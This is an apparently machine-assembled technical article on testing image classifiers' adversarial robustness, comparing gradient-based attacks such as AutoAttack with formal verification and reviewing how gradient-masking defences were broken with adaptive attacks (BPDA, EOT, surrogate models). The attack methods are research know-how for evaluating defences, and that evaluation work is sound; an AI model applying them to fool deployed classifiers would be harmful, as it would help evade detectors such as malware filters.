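# Adversarial attacks and formal verification as evidence for robustness and explanation claims

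## What robustness claims say, and the two ways to test them

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to the human eye, because an adversary has changed the pixel values to cause the error. The altered copy is an adversarial example. Some researchers study robustness because real adversaries exist, such as malware authors trying to evade a detector. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a system that withstands a determined adversary will probably also withstand harmful changes that arise by chance.

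To test whether a network is robust, researchers can either search for a change to its input that fools it, which is called an attack, or prove mathematically that no such change exists, which is called verification. An attack can miss a change that exists, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. Verification can err in the other direction, by failing to find a proof for a network that is robust.

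### The claim about a single image

A network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. For each image, it computes ten scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Suppose the image shows a 7, and the network gives "7" a score of 9.1, "1" a score of 6.4 and every other digit less than 6.4. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 9.1 − 6.4 = 2.7. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

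Next comes a limit on the changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the input that the claim allows. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use an MNIST 7 with ε = 0.05: on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, each pixel may move up or down by as much as 0.05, independently of all the others. The images that satisfy this limit make up the permitted region around the original. (This way of measuring change, by the largest shift in any one pixel, is the ℓ∞ norm. Another common choice, the ℓ2 norm, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.)

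Write *x* for the original image, *c* for its correct class and *f*ᵢ for the score of class *i*. The robustness claim is then

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{i\neq c} f_i(x') > 0 .$$

In words: for every input in the region, the margin is positive. Its denial is that some input in the region has a margin of zero or less. Such an input is a counterexample, and for a robustness claim "counterexample" and "adversarial example" mean the same thing. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which counts here as a failure.)

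*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) expresses a property of a network as an implication: if the input lies in a set 𝒳, the output lies in a set 𝒴. Robustness is one such property, where 𝒳 is the region around the image and 𝒴 is the set of score lists in which the correct class ranks first. For a network that steers a vehicle, 𝒴 could be the set of commands that respect a safety limit.

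The region is part of the claim, so a counterexample at ε = 0.1 does not refute a claim made for ε = 0.05, though it may well make the claim less interesting. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a stated region, a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

### Searching and proving

One counterexample refutes the claim, and anyone can check the counterexample by confirming that the image lies in the region and running the network on it once. Failed searches can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the region holds too many images to try them all. Even if each pixel can take only 256 brightness levels, the region around the MNIST 7 holds more than 10⁸⁷⁰ images. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

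Random testing hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Random sampling can support a weaker claim about how common failures are. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that samples inputs until they show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the share of adversarial examples in a region is below some threshold. That is enough for some purposes, but the robustness claim is still false if one image in a trillion in the region fools the network, because an adversary needs to find only one such image.

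An attack is a search for counterexamples. Most strong attacks compute the network's gradient, which measures how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel, and move the image in the direction that lowers the margin. The usual benchmark today is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks published in 2020. Finding a counterexample disproves the robustness claim. A failed attack does not prove the claim, but it is better evidence when the attack is strong and well adapted.

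A verifier is a program that takes a network and a stated property and returns "proved", "counterexample found" or "unknown". A proof that no counterexample exists in the region is called a certificate. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" falsely, and complete if, given enough time, it never returns "unknown". Soundness makes a certificate trustworthy, and it doesn't require completeness. For example, a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but incomplete.

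A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle whether a property holds only if it has enough time. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, note that complete verification is NP-complete, and the running time of the known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit. At the annual competition for these tools, every problem consists of a network, a property and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If a complete verifier runs out of time, the user doesn't learn whether the property holds, just as when an incomplete verifier fails to reach an answer.

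Unless a verifier is complete and has finished running, a missing certificate means "unknown", because a counterexample may exist or the method may have been too crude to rule one out. This is easy to misread because many papers use a verifier with only two outputs, and some describe every input without a certificate as "non-robust". In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) call that verdict a false negative when the input is in fact robust.

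A robustness claim is true exactly when the lowest margin anywhere in the region is positive. Suppose that for the MNIST 7 this minimum is 0.4, though nobody knows it. An attack evaluates the margin at actual images, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum; it might stop at 0.9. A verifier that doesn't solve the problem exactly computes a lower bound, a value that the margin provably never drops below. A crude verifier might compute −1.3, which doesn't settle the claim, so it returns "unknown". A tighter one might compute 0.1 and return "proved". If the minimum were instead −0.2, the attack could still stop at 0.9, but no sound verifier could compute a positive bound. Li and colleagues describe attack and verification in these terms, as over-estimation and under-estimation of the same quantity, and they observe that an attack guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever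 one exists would be a complete verifier.

Instead of fixing the budget ε, one can use attacks and verifiers to bound the smallest change that fools the network on a given image. As Baluta and colleagues put it, attacks give upper bounds on the size of that change and verifiers give lower bounds. If an attack succeeds at 0.08 and a verifier proves the claim for 0.03, the smallest successful change lies between the two.

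The competition's rules reflect the fact that a counterexample is quicker to check than a certificate. A correct "proved" or "counterexample found" earns ten points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, which must supply a counterexample that they can run. A false "proved" that no other tool contradicted would presumably keep its points.

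### From one image to a test set

Published results usually give a percentage over a test set rather than a result for one image. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the robustness claim holds. Researchers usually can't compute it exactly, except on small or specially trained networks, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it.

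Consider a test set of 1,000 inputs, of which the network classifies 900 correctly before anyone changes anything. The other 100 are already failures. An attack finds counterexamples for 300 of the 900, which leaves 600. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore 60%, and this is an upper bound, because some of the 600 survivors may have counterexamples that the attack missed. A sound verifier then proves the claim for 450 inputs. Certified accuracy is 45%, and this is a lower bound, because some inputs without a certificate may be robust all the same. True robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%. The 150 inputs in between are undecided: the attack has not broken them and the verifier has not proved them robust. (The 450 and the 300 cannot overlap. If they did, either the verifier would be unsound or the supposed counterexample would be invalid.)

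Either number alone can mislead, especially when comparing networks. Suppose a second network has 55% robust accuracy under attack and 50% certified accuracy. The first network does better under attack, at 60%, but has lower certified accuracy, at 45%. The ranges between each network's two figures overlap, so we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

In practice, the gap between the share of images proved robust and the share that survive attack ranges from very wide to zero. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) tests a small MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons on 100 images at ε = 0.026. The network classified 99 correctly, and 90 survived attack. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 40 of those robust with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, which left 50 undecided. The paper's own verifier left 13 undecided. On a far larger network,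 which its developers had trained to be easy to verify, both bounds were 25%, but the network classified only 29% of the unmodified images correctly.

The lower bound depends heavily on the verifier. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several verifiers on the same network and the same 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ2 budget. Attacks put the upper bound at 72.5%, while certified accuracy was 2.5% with one verifier and 63.5% with another. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, just as high robust accuracy under a weak attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

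A percentage over a test set is also a different kind of claim from a certificate for one image. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one counterexample falsifies a certified claim but not an empirical robust accuracy, which already allows for failures. In the example above, one more adversarial example among the 600 survivors would only lower the upper bound from 60% to 59.9%. But an adversarial example for one of the 450 certified inputs would refute that input's certificate and cast doubt on the other 449, since the same program produced them.

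The average also doesn't describe the inputs that are easiest to attack. To test these, Jung and Szyller picked training images that appeared to lie close to a decision boundary, gave them wrong labels and trained the network on them. In one setting, with 1% of the training images relabelled, attacks succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. For the relabelled images that the network had learned, attacks changed its prediction back to the true class 91.10% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the design, since they chose images near the boundary and the attack only had to undo an artificial label. Still, the ordinary robust accuracy had barely changed, so that figure alone would not have revealed the weak spots.

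The bracket of 45% to 60% is exact for those 1,000 inputs, but applying it to future inputs adds sampling error. With 100 images, as in the MNIST test above, a share of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Claims about explanations have the same logical form as the claim about a single image. Saying that certain pixels explain why the network classifies an image as a 7, as Boumazouza and colleagues use the term, means that the prediction stays the same for every image in the region that leaves those pixels unchanged. One image in the region that keeps those pixels but gets a different label refutes the explanation.

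## What AutoAttack does and what its failure shows

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular way to search for adversarial examples. PGD starts from the original image, or from a random point in the permitted region, and repeats the same step many times. It moves the image in the direction that raises a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. If the move leaves the region, PGD puts the image back at the nearest point inside it. For a budget that limits each pixel separately, the step is

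$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where *L* is the loss, η is the step size and *P* is the projection back into the region. Take the MNIST 7 with ε = 0.05 and a step size of 0.01. Each step brightens or darkens every pixel by 0.01, whichever raises the loss. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than 0.05 from its original value, or past black or white. The attack succeeds if the label changes along the way.

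Anyone running PGD must choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice of either can make a fragile network look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). They found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations of PGD, so an evaluation with 1,000 iterations may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

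Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it goes. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the region, so that early moves can cross it. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image so far. This makes the search broad early on and local later. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested.

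### The four attacks

**APGD with cross-entropy loss** runs first. Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. It converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class *c*:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_c, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} .$$

This loss has a weakness, which shows in its gradient:

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_c)\,\nabla f_c + \sum_{i\neq c} p_i\,\nabla f_i .$$

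When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − *p*_c and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The MNIST 7 had a score of 9.1 for "7" and 6.4 for "1", which gives "7" a probability of about 94% if we ignore the other digits. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, so all the network's counterexamples remain. But the probability of "1" falls to about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient vanishes. This is one kind of gradient masking, and it affected a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence that classified 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the next attack in the ensemble reduced it to 41.16%.

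**Targeted APGD** keeps the same search but uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" are the scores). Write *f*₍₁₎ ≥ *f*₍₂₎ ≥ *f*₍₃₎ and so on for the scores in descending order. The basic version is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{f_c - \max_{i\neq c} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}} .$$

The numerator is the margin. If the third-highest score for the MNIST 7 is 4.1, the loss is −2.7/5.0 = −0.54. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −270/500, which is still −0.54 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between scores.

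AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class *t*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{f_c - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(f_{(3)}+f_{(4)})} .$$

(The denominator has to change because, if *t* were the class in third place, the old one would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1.) The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Targeting each class in turn can greatly reduce the measured robust accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 network, it was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted version.

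**Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. At each iteration, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it, and pulls the result back towards the original image. If the smallest change it finds is within ε, that change is a counterexample. The original untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes.

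**Square Attack** uses the network's scores but not its gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three attacks fail. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and the search stops after at most 5,000 queries.

The attacks run in this order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust under AutoAttack if all four fail on it.

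Some networks can be tested without all four attacks. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded what each attack added. They tested three conventional robust networks and one whose defence masks its gradients. The table shows results for the masked network and for a WideResNet, the conventional network on which targeted APGD added the most.

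| Attacks run | WideResNet: success rate | WideResNet: queries per image | WideResNet: total time | Masked network: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 1 min | 65.6% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 9 min | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 21 min | 76.7% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 41 min | 86.3% |

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks more than quadrupled the running time and found nothing. On the masked network, Square Attack added almost ten percentage points. Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks alone for conventional robust networks, and the full ensemble when masking is suspected. But a tester may not suspect masking until Square Attack succeeds. Shortening the attacks themselves can also raise the measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of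 steps from 100 to 40, and reported robust accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the published ones. Since FAB contributed almost nothing in the ablation, the missing steps probably account for most of the difference.

### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 and used it to re-test defences from recent conferences. On 48 of 49 networks with deterministic outputs, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. On the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an evaluation that restarted PGD 180 times. For defences that add randomness to the network, AutoAttack's result was more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine tests.

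Most of the networks that held up best were built with adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. In the best-known early example, from 2018, accuracy under attack fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack then became the standard test behind RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The top network for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to this network after training, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, an apparent gain of about a point and a half. But an attack adapted to that operation reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the leading network's. RobustBench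 ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, so MeanSparse is second. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack column and names MeanSparse as the most robust model. Bunzel also notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records may not reflect the best that anyone can now train.

### From "none found" to "none exists"

If AutoAttack finds no counterexample for an image, concluding that none exists requires assuming that the search covered the region well enough, that the attack rarely misses counterexamples, and that this low miss rate, measured on other networks, also holds for the network under test.

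Coverage is the hardest of these to defend directly. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses it for text classifiers, where the attacker tries a finite list of paraphrases. A failed search is informative only if the list covers the neighbourhood of the original text finely enough. For images, no attack comes near that. To ensure that every image in the region around the MNIST 7 lies within 0.0125, in each pixel, of an image we had tried, we would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ trials, or about 10²³⁶. AutoAttack makes a few thousand, using gradients and small improvements in the scores to guide its search. This works when the margin falls gradually on the way to a counterexample. If a counterexample sits in a small pocket surrounded by high margins, neither the gradients nor the scores guide the search towards it.

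We can set coverage aside and treat the attack as a diagnostic test with a miss rate. Let *v* be the share of correctly classified inputs that are vulnerable, meaning that a counterexample exists for them, and let *m* be the share of vulnerable inputs on which the attack fails. Every robust input survives, as does a share *m* of the vulnerable ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{survived}) = \frac{v\,m}{v\,m + (1-v)} .$$

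Suppose 400 of 1,000 correctly classified inputs are vulnerable. If the attack misses 1% of the vulnerable inputs, 4 of them survive alongside the 600 robust ones, so a surviving input is vulnerable with probability 4/604, or 0.7%. If the attack misses half, 200 vulnerable inputs survive, and the probability is 200/800, or 25%. If it misses all of them, the probability is 40%, the same as before the test.

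An assumed vulnerable share of 40% is realistic for the leaderboard only if AutoAttack misses few vulnerable images. Bunzel reports that its 98 CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49% accuracy on unmodified images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, so the attack breaks about 39% of the images that the networks classify correctly. The vulnerable share also includes any vulnerable images the attack missed. If it missed 1% of them, the share is still close to 39% and the calculation holds. If it missed half, the share would have to be 78%. For someone who has only the attack's results, a surviving image would then be vulnerable with probability 39/61, or 64%, rather than the 25% that the 40% assumption gives.

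Even if an attack misses only 1% of vulnerable inputs, its failure supports a conclusion only about individual inputs. With 400 vulnerable inputs and independent misses, the attack has about a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of catching them all. A tester could reasonably trust any one input that survives the attack, but should still expect a few of the survivors to be vulnerable.

The remaining assumption is that the miss rate carries over from one network to another, and Croce and Hein's results show that this can fail badly for a single attack. On the adversarially trained network from 2018, APGD with cross-entropy missed only 1.6% of the images that the full ensemble broke. On another CIFAR-10 defence, whose robust accuracy the full ensemble reduced to zero, it missed 96%. A tester who applied the 2018 network's miss rate to this defence would have accepted a robust accuracy of 89% instead of zero.

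An ensemble is much less exposed to this, which is why AutoAttack combines four different attacks: one can succeed where another fails. In the 2020 tests, every component except targeted APGD fell behind the best attack by more than 50 points on at least one network, but another component always worked. That does not guarantee that any of the four will work on the next defence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by excluding from its leaderboard networks whose gradients are zero, networks with random outputs, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Standard attacks often fail on these networks even though the defence is no stronger. Any confidence in AutoAttack based on the leaderboard therefore applies only to the kinds of network that the rules admit.

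### The case for attacks, and the missing number

Attack-based testing takes little compute and works on networks far too large for exact methods. In the ablation, the full ensemble took about 2.5 seconds per image on a large modern network, using one graphics processor. In the small MNIST test described earlier, α,β-CROWN left half the images undecided with up to 2,000 seconds for each. Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on robust accuracy because exact methods do not scale and the lower bounds from certificates are often far too low, especially for networks trained without certification in mind.

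A fixed test also makes results comparable. Before AutoAttack, researchers chose their own attacks and settings, and the 2020 re-tests showed that many published robustness figures were too high. RobustBench's organisers run the same attacks with the same settings on every network, independently of its developers. Attacks designed for a particular defence can be stronger, but RobustBench points out that they take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised. It uses them to complement AutoAttack, and lists their results when they show lower robust accuracy.

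MeanSparse shows that the same test can be weaker against one network than against another, which limits how well their scores can be compared. Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, and 17 defences moved by at least five places.

The successes, on the other hand, are certain. If AutoAttack breaks 39% of a network's correctly classified images, no later discovery can reverse that.

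Some evidence also suggests that AutoAttack's miss rate on conventional networks is low. For several adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the developers ran an additional attack alongside AutoAttack. It lowered robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56% on one network, from 65.88% to 65.87% on another, and from 64.64% to 64.58% on a third. The drops would probably be larger if AutoAttack were missing many counterexamples that a thorough search could find.

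All of this compares attacks only with other attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough such comparison. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with equal query budgets and scored each one against the best result that any of them achieved on each image. For changes limited per pixel, targeted APGD scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 97.6%. No attack in the benchmark reached 100%, which suggests that combining attacks helps. Because the scores are relative to the best results in the pool, a counterexample that every attack misses doesn't affect them.

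Cinà and colleagues also found that implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%, apparently because they used different losses by default. A miss rate measured with one implementation may not even apply to another implementation of the same attack.

Scionis and colleagues object that high robust accuracy under AutoAttack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack gives no way to tell which. They instead select ensembles from a large pool of attacks and measure how close each ensemble comes to the pool's best results. Judged over a range of budgets, these ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences for ℓ2 changes and on up to 10 of 13 for per-pixel changes. AutoAttack therefore left room for improvement, but this comparison can't show how much room remains,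 because the pool's best result is itself only an upper bound on true robustness.

Agreement between attacks is similarly ambiguous. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack with a different objective, matches AutoAttack's robustness estimates without repeated restarts. The estimates may be close to the true value, but both attacks follow gradients, so they could miss the same counterexamples.

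To measure the miss rate, a tester needs to know which inputs are vulnerable from a source other than the attack, such as a certificate or a counterexample planted in advance. One of the MNIST networks in the 2020 tests came with certificates. It classified 98.38% of unmodified images correctly and 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a verifier had proved 93.32% robust. AutoAttack therefore missed vulnerable images in at most 0.64% of the test set, so an image that survives the attack has at most a 0.7% chance of being vulnerable. The miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 13%, a wider range because so few images were vulnerable.

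The developers had trained that network to be easy to verify. The CIFAR-10 network from the same paper is also on RobustBench, and its two bounds are also close, at 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proved. But it classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the top-ranked network. Nobody has comparable certificates for the top-ranked network, and an attack's low miss rate on a network built for verification is weak evidence about its miss rate on a network that wasn't.

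## Defences that AutoAttack overrates, and tests that expose this

For some defences, researchers have since used stronger attacks to find roughly how many vulnerable images AutoAttack missed. Most of these defences scored highly because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines gradient masking as occurring when the gradient at an image doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Researchers usually respond with an adaptive attack, which they design for one particular defence after studying how it works.

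### What makes gradients useless

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel of the MNIST 7 to the nearest tenth before classifying it. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and still does if an attacker raises it by 0.01. Such tiny changes don't affect the scores, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack have no direction to follow. But with ε = 0.05 the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, so counterexamples can still exist. Square Attack doesn't need gradients, but it is a weak search on many networks. Anyone could therefore build a defence that AutoAttack overrates by adding a rounding step to a network on which Square Attack does badly. An adaptive attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the scores but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the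 gradient. For rounding, it is often enough to treat the step as leaving the pixel unchanged.

Other defences add random noise to the image or transform it at random. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, so a step that works against one random draw may fail against another. Randomness can also mislead Square Attack, which keeps any change that improves the scores, even if the improvement was luck. The standard adaptation, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws. AutoAttack has a separate version for random models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes cases in which the random version was weaker than the standard one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws can give an ineffective direction, so they concentrate their attack on the vulnerable draws.

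A third source of masking is the loss. The previous section showed how cross-entropy saturates when a network is very confident, but gradients can also be imbalanced. The margin is the difference between two scores, and an attacker can reduce it by lowering the correct class's score or raising another's. If one score has a much larger gradient, the attack changes that score almost exclusively, even when changing the other would lead to a counterexample. Dividing the margin by a scale factor, as AutoAttack's DLR loss does, doesn't rebalance the two gradients. An attack can avoid this problem by working on the two scores separately before combining them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with accompanying software, reports that an attack built on this idea beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also describes evidence that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, the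 most trusted family of defences, masks gradients under some training settings.

Other defences do a lot of computation on each image before classifying it. Attacking them requires tracing the gradient back through every step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. Testers have often used approximate gradients instead, and a bad approximation sends the attack in the wrong direction. An adaptive attack can store a few intermediate results and recompute the rest, or use the gradient of a shorter version of the computation.

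AutoAttack can also miss counterexamples because it ignores part of the defence. Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, put a simple detector in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Depending on the version of the detector, between 0% and 7% of AutoAttack's images got through, compared with 41% to 55% for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for small changes. They conclude that AutoAttack makes unrealistically strong changes. The result also shows that AutoAttack would be a misleading test of that detector. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, so even 55% may underestimate how many adversarial images could get through.

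### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. Many of these were broken in groups. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA and EOT to attack a group of new defences (seven by Talluri's count, eight by that of Carlini and colleagues). They showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that masked gradients explained these defences' apparent success.

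By 2020, most researchers proposing a defence knew they should try adaptive attacks, and most reported doing so. Tramèr and three co-authors re-examined thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, designed a loss suited to gradient descent, chose a way to minimise it, and repeated these steps as they learned from failed attempts. They published the results for every defence they had initially selected. One of them, k-winners-take-all, kept 19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and none under their attack. Five of the thirteen were detectors, for which AutoAttack has no suitable loss.

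In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that adapt to each image at test time. A later result suggests that such a defence may add little. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested SODEF, which runs a numerical solver on each input. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% with approximate gradients but 49.28% with full gradients, lower than the 53.69% of the same classifier without SODEF.

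### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against this defence to the defence's long computation and randomness, and to gradients that vanish or explode during that computation.

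DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Its developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim varied the gradient and the attack separately. With PGD and averaging over random draws, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from a shortened version of the purifier. With those better gradients, AutoAttack still gave 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD. On DISCO, which purifies images without a diffusion model, robust accuracy fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero.

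*ADBM* (2024) judged the DiffPure evaluations still insufficient, partly because Lee and Kim's shortened version doesn't give the full gradient. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found faults in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through a purifier. Some averaged over too few random draws. A rounding error could make the backward computation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. For purifiers that also use the original image while denoising, the programs left out part of the gradient. After Kassis and colleagues fixed these faults, AutoAttack did significantly better than the attacks in earlier work. So on these defences, faulty gradients explain at least some of AutoAttack's misses, and its search method explains less than Lee and Kim's comparison suggests.

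Most earlier work scored random defences by purifying the final attacked image once and recording the label. If an image fools the defence 30% of the time, the defence passes this test 70% of the time, but an attacker who could submit the image ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked on any of several purifications, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. However, this scoring also penalises randomness itself. An unaltered image that the defence misclassifies 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten tries. Kassis and colleagues propose taking a majority vote over several purified copies, which recovers some robustness against changes within the usual budget.

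Smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels also defeat the majority vote. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers under this attack, while its own purifier remains substantially more robust. The attack limits changes by how similar the images look rather than by ε, so its successes can't refute a claim about ε = 8/255, though they do matter for defending against real attackers.

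### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) presented a defence that needs no adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, gives them all to one network, and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer or class dominates. The developers tested the defence with AutoAttack, including the version for randomised models, and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

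Other evidence also favoured the defence. When an attacker starts from a blank image and pushes it towards "cat" without any limit, cat-like features appear. This behaviour is common in robust networks and suggests that the gradients carry useful information.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its public code, which gave a somewhat weaker CIFAR-10 model, and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. They started with plain PGD and added one adaptation at a time.

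| Attack | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + attack a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax masked the gradients, so images were generated by attacking a version of the defence that used a plain average instead, then tested on the original defence. This gave the largest single gain in attack success on CIFAR-10. None of the techniques was new, and all the attacks had the same budget.

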